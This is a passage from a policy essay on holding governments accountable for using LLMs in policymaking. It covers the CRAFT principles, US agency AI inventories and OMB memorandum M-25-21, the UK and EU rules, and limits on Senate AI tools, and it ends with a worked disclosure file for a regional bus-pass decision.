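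Officials could use an LLM to write a polite rejection of every objection, so a right to a reply is much stronger if the assembly withholds the money until it is satisfied with the answers.

### The CRAFT principles

In July 2026 Fourie and colleagues proposed five principles for using LLMs in policymaking: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency (CRAFT). They divide policymaking into collecting, interpreting and synthesising information, then drafting, and apply the principles to all four stages.

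| Principle | What policymakers should do | What the principle leaves unenforced |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide whether and for what to use an LLM, choose the model and infrastructure deliberately, and stay able to work without them | Nobody tests whether staff can still do the work |
| Rigour | Check output against original sources and with experts | Staff need not record what they checked |
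| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision to which the LLM contributed | No forum has the task of questioning that person, and no penalty follows a bad answer |
| Fairness | Work out whom the model has under-represented, and look for other sources about them | Those groups have no right to a reply |
| Transparency | State where and how they used the LLM, in more detail if it affected the substance | There is no deadline, and no duty to keep prompts |

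Fourie and colleagues recognise that these principles depend on one another. They argue that accountability is possible only where policymakers already have control and rigour, and that disclosure supports a policy's legitimacy only if policymakers have applied the other four principles. A department that publishes a notice about its use of AI but checks nothing therefore does very little for the policy's legitimacy.

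They also disclose that they used an LLM to help collect and synthesise sources, criticise and edit the paper, and draft its summary table. That disclosure is reasonable for a short paper whose authors take responsibility for every claim. But it does not name the model or include any prompts, so a similar disclosure for a £20 million policy would not answer most of Ascher's questions. Voluntary principles cannot create an auditor or a right of reply, so a legislature would have to create them or a government would have to bind itself to provide them.

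### American inventories and memorandum M-25-21

The US Congress requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* includes Worker PLUS, a microsimulation program. The department describes it as an open-source tool that helps policymakers and researchers estimate how many workers would take paid leave under different policies, and what the benefits would cost. It lists the program as in use and not "high-impact".

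Worker PLUS is open source, so a critic can download it, change an assumption and see how the results differ, which most machine analysis does not allow. But the entry does not identify any proposal for which officials have used Worker PLUS. Another entry describes software that scores public feedback by how likely it is to be "actionable", so that staff can decide what to read first. That entry does not explain which comments the software scores or what makes a comment actionable.

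Chatbots are even harder to trace. The department reports ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on a single line, for writing first drafts of documents, briefings and communications. This follows the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including first drafts and summaries of long reports, because the office considers separate entries impracticable. If the bus pass were an American federal policy, the summary that persuaded the minister could go without an entry of its own. Even for tools with their own entries, the office's form has no field for prompts, the model version or the policy affected.

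OMB also excludes AI used for basic or applied research, with some exceptions, such as research to develop an AI tool for the agency or research that significantly influences decisions about individuals. An agency might argue that a study of what raises youth employment is applied research, and exclude the AI used in it.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB memorandum M-25-21, 2025) contains the main rules on how agencies use AI. It reserves most safeguards for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government programmes, or health and safety. The 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact include traffic control and parole decisions, but not rulemaking or policy analysis.

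The general definition could still cover some policy work. A limit on truck drivers' hours is binding and affects safety, so an LLM's estimate of crash risk would probably count as high-impact if the limit depended mainly on it. But the agency itself decides whether the definition applies, and it can argue that an official's judgement was the principal basis. Of the 28 tools the Department of Labor lists individually, it marks only one as high-impact, a program that removes personal information from text.

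OMB's memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. OMB wants this done at the lowest appropriate level, which makes approval faster, but a congressional committee would probably want to question someone senior enough to have stopped the project. People affected by an AI-enabled decision should be able to appeal where appropriate. An appeal can help someone who loses a benefit, but not someone who objects to the forecast behind a new policy. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public.

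An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The same officer maintains the inventory and promotes the use of AI. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An auditor who reported to Congress would not have this conflict of interest.

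### The British standard and the EU AI Act

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, British central government departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record for Consult, for example, explains how the software labels replies to consultations. Departments were slow to comply at first. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the government had announced that the standard would be compulsory. The number has grown since then. But like an American inventory entry, each record describes a tool rather than each policy on which officials used it, so even a complete set would not show which chatbot officials used to help write a particular briefing.

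The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, argue that the Act leaves the use of AI in making laws and regulations largely uncovered. Its high-risk list has a category for justice and democratic processes, but this covers only systems used by courts and similar bodies that settle disputes, or used to influence elections or voting. A system that drafts a law or sorts replies to a consultation is not on the list. The European Commission can add uses only within the listed areas, so covering lawmaking would probably require new legislation.

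The Act requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, which could include laws and consultation results. It exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Almost any government could claim this exemption, even if the reviewer had only skimmed the text. The duties on companies that supply general-purpose models begin when someone supplies a model commercially, so they may not apply to a tool that a parliament builds for itself.

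Rangone and Megale propose codes of conduct and clearer guidelines from the Commission. Individual countries could also add their own rules, though these would differ from one country to the next. They would adjust safeguards to the type of task:

- "Core" uses, such as drafting laws, finding rules to repeal and analysing consultations, would need human oversight, transparency, explanations and public data.
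- "Quasi-core" uses, such as grouping amendments and assessing the impact of regulations, would need transparency and public data.
- "Ancillary" uses, such as transcription and summaries of bills, would need only a general public notice.

However, the type of task doesn't reliably show how much a tool matters. A forecast of how many jobs the bus pass would create is part of an impact assessment, but it could settle the decision. Software that drafts the clause on lost passes would have little effect. Rangone and Megale themselves note that technicians make value choices in impact assessments, such as what a human life is worth, and they want people to guide the AI on those choices.

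### Legislatures with fewer tools

A parliament that receives a full record also needs the means to use it. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* reports that in 2026 US Senate staff could use three chat tools: Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise. The sergeant at arms, who oversees the Senate's cybersecurity, had not authorised agents, which carry out a series of tasks on their own. The approved tools could not independently open Senate files or email. House staff could use tools from four companies, including Anthropic, for specified purposes.

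Federal agencies had instructions to adopt AI quickly, and the Department of Labor's inventory includes tools that write computer code. With only a chat window, Senate staff could test whether a prompt gives the same answer twice, but it would be much harder for them to re-sort 100,000 public comments or rebuild an agency's forecast.

The Senate committee responsible for the rules says they protect the chamber's data. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, agrees that leaks are a serious risk. But he told NPR that the sergeant at arms also has an incentive to be cautious, having to face possible blame if something went wrong. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group and so has an interest in wider use of AI, called such security arguments a pretext.

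A parliament could avoid much of the security problem by examining agencies' records on separate computers that hold no emails or private files. Where possible, it should also use an AI model from a different supplier than the agency's, since the same model may repeat the agency's mistakes. But better software will not help much if a committee has one researcher for forty policies. Researchers need time to decide which assumptions to test, and they may need to hire an economist or a statistician.

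### Dependence on suppliers

Suppliers can limit what a government can disclose. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026), the British government has a deal with OpenAI and a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. Officials at the technology ministry called these relationships "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they planned to develop the tools further instead of using them as sold. A purchasing contract is the obvious place to secure access to old model versions, notice of changes and an auditor's right to run tests, and a looser agreement may include none of these.

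A government can depend on a supplier even when it builds its own tool. Government developers built Consult, but Privacy International reports that it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. If OpenAI changes or withdraws the model, the government may be unable to repeat an old analysis, even if it has kept its own code.

In M-25-21, OMB advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent dependence on one supplier, and to prefer products that work with other products. When an agency cannot inspect a model, OMB lets it test the model by sending queries, or by giving test data to the supplier and receiving the results. If the supplier runs the test, the agency has to trust the supplier to test its own product.

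A government could store an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, on its own computers. The stored copy would not change, and an auditor could use it years later. The government would have to pay for computers and specialists, and the model might be less capable than the best commercial ones. The government could use the stored model for findings it may have to defend and a commercial model for routine editing.

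### The option of not using AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticises American state leaders for discussing how to introduce AI before deciding whether to use it. Fourie and colleagues treat the decision whether to use AI as part of control. British appraisal already requires analysts to compare new options with "business as usual", and the region could apply the same rule to its own methods. If two analysts could review the research on free fares in six weeks, an LLM would have to offer a clear advantage over them, including the time needed for checking and record-keeping.

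Skerry would prefer agencies not to use AI in rulemaking. She wants those that do to consult staff and their unions beforehand, and to publish comparisons of the AI's results with human alternatives. These comparisons would also be useful to people who support using AI in rulemaking.

Even an agency with expertise in AI can choose not to use it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises other agencies on algorithmic tools, has declared that it neither uses nor intends to use AI covered by M-25-21, according to Skerry. But an agency has this choice only while its staff can do the work themselves. The region could have its analysts write one briefing in ten without an LLM, which would keep their skills in use and provide a comparison for the other nine.

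### Duties in proportion to influence

The main practical objection to heavy duties is that they would deter useful analysis. An official who must complete a long file before asking an LLM to find studies on rural buses may skip the search. Worse, she may use an LLM on her own phone and tell nobody, which would hide the AI use that the rule was meant to expose. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Senator Bernie Moreno says his office often uses an AI system called Albert for research and complains that the Senate's rules are "crazy". His office did not tell NPR what software powers Albert or whether it complies with those rules.

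Supporters of disclosure can answer by scaling the duties to the machine's influence on the decision. Fourie and colleagues do this when they ask for more disclosure as an LLM's role moves from wording to substance. Suppose the region writes 400 briefings a year with some help from an LLM:

| What the LLM did | Duty | Briefings | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the wording | One line in a yearly statement | 300 | 1 minute | 5 hours |
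| Found studies that staff then read | A note in the briefing, with prompts and answers kept | 80 | 30 minutes | 40 hours |
| Produced a finding on which the decision depends | A full file, a rerun and replies to objections | 20 | 30 hours | 600 hours |

This would take 645 hours a year, less than half of one person's working time. A full file for every briefing would take 12,000 hours, or about seven people's working time. These times are invented, but the saving would be large wherever most uses are minor.

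To decide which duty applies, officials could ask whether the recommendation would change if the LLM's output were wrong. They will sometimes misjudge this, and they have an incentive to understate the LLM's influence. For example, an official might record the shortening of a research summary as a change of wording, even though the shorter version left out the only study that found no effect. An auditor should therefore also check a sample of the cases recorded as minor, and officials in doubt should choose the stricter duty.

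### A file for the bus pass

For the bus pass, the full file could begin with two pages for the assembly's transport committee, with the records behind them:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Spend £20 million a year on the bus pass instead of a wage subsidy |
| Use of AI | An LLM found and summarised studies and wrote the code for the forecast; it did not rank the schemes |
| Model | Name, exact version and settings; the supplier guarantees access for two years after the vote |
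| Record | 46 prompts and all 130 answers, including rejected ones, with the forecast's code and data |
| Forecast | Pass: 1,500 more young people in work, 900 of them from the poorest fifth of households. Subsidy: 2,000, with 400 from the poorest fifth. Past forecasts of the total typically missed by 1,000 |
| Value judgement | The minister counted each job for the poorest fifth as three jobs; at any value below two, the subsidy ranks first |
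| Checks | Staff checked the 40 claims on which the recommendation depends and corrected three; a librarian found six studies that the LLM had missed |
| Rerun | The assembly's research office got the same forecast from the code, and a second LLM found the same main studies |
| Who answers | The head of transport analysis for the method; the minister for the value judgement and the decision |
| Objections | 31 distinct points, each with a reply; the region's lawyers agree with a bus company that its contract forbids fare changes before 2028 |
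| Alternative to AI | Two analysts would have needed six weeks for the research review |

Committee members could use this without knowing how an LLM works. Counting each job for someone in the poorest fifth as three jobs gives the pass 3,300 points and the subsidy 2,800. If the pass helped 700 people from the poorest fifth instead of 900, its score would fall to 2,700 and the subsidy would come first. A difference of about 200 people would change the ranking, and the forecast's total is often wrong by 1,000. One member might ask the minister to try both schemes in a few towns before choosing. Another might accept the forecast but argue that a job for the poorest should count as one and a half.

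If the entry on objections shows that the contract forbids fare changes before 2028, the committee can ask the minister why she wants the £20 million this year, and the assembly can keep the money out of the budget until she has an answer.
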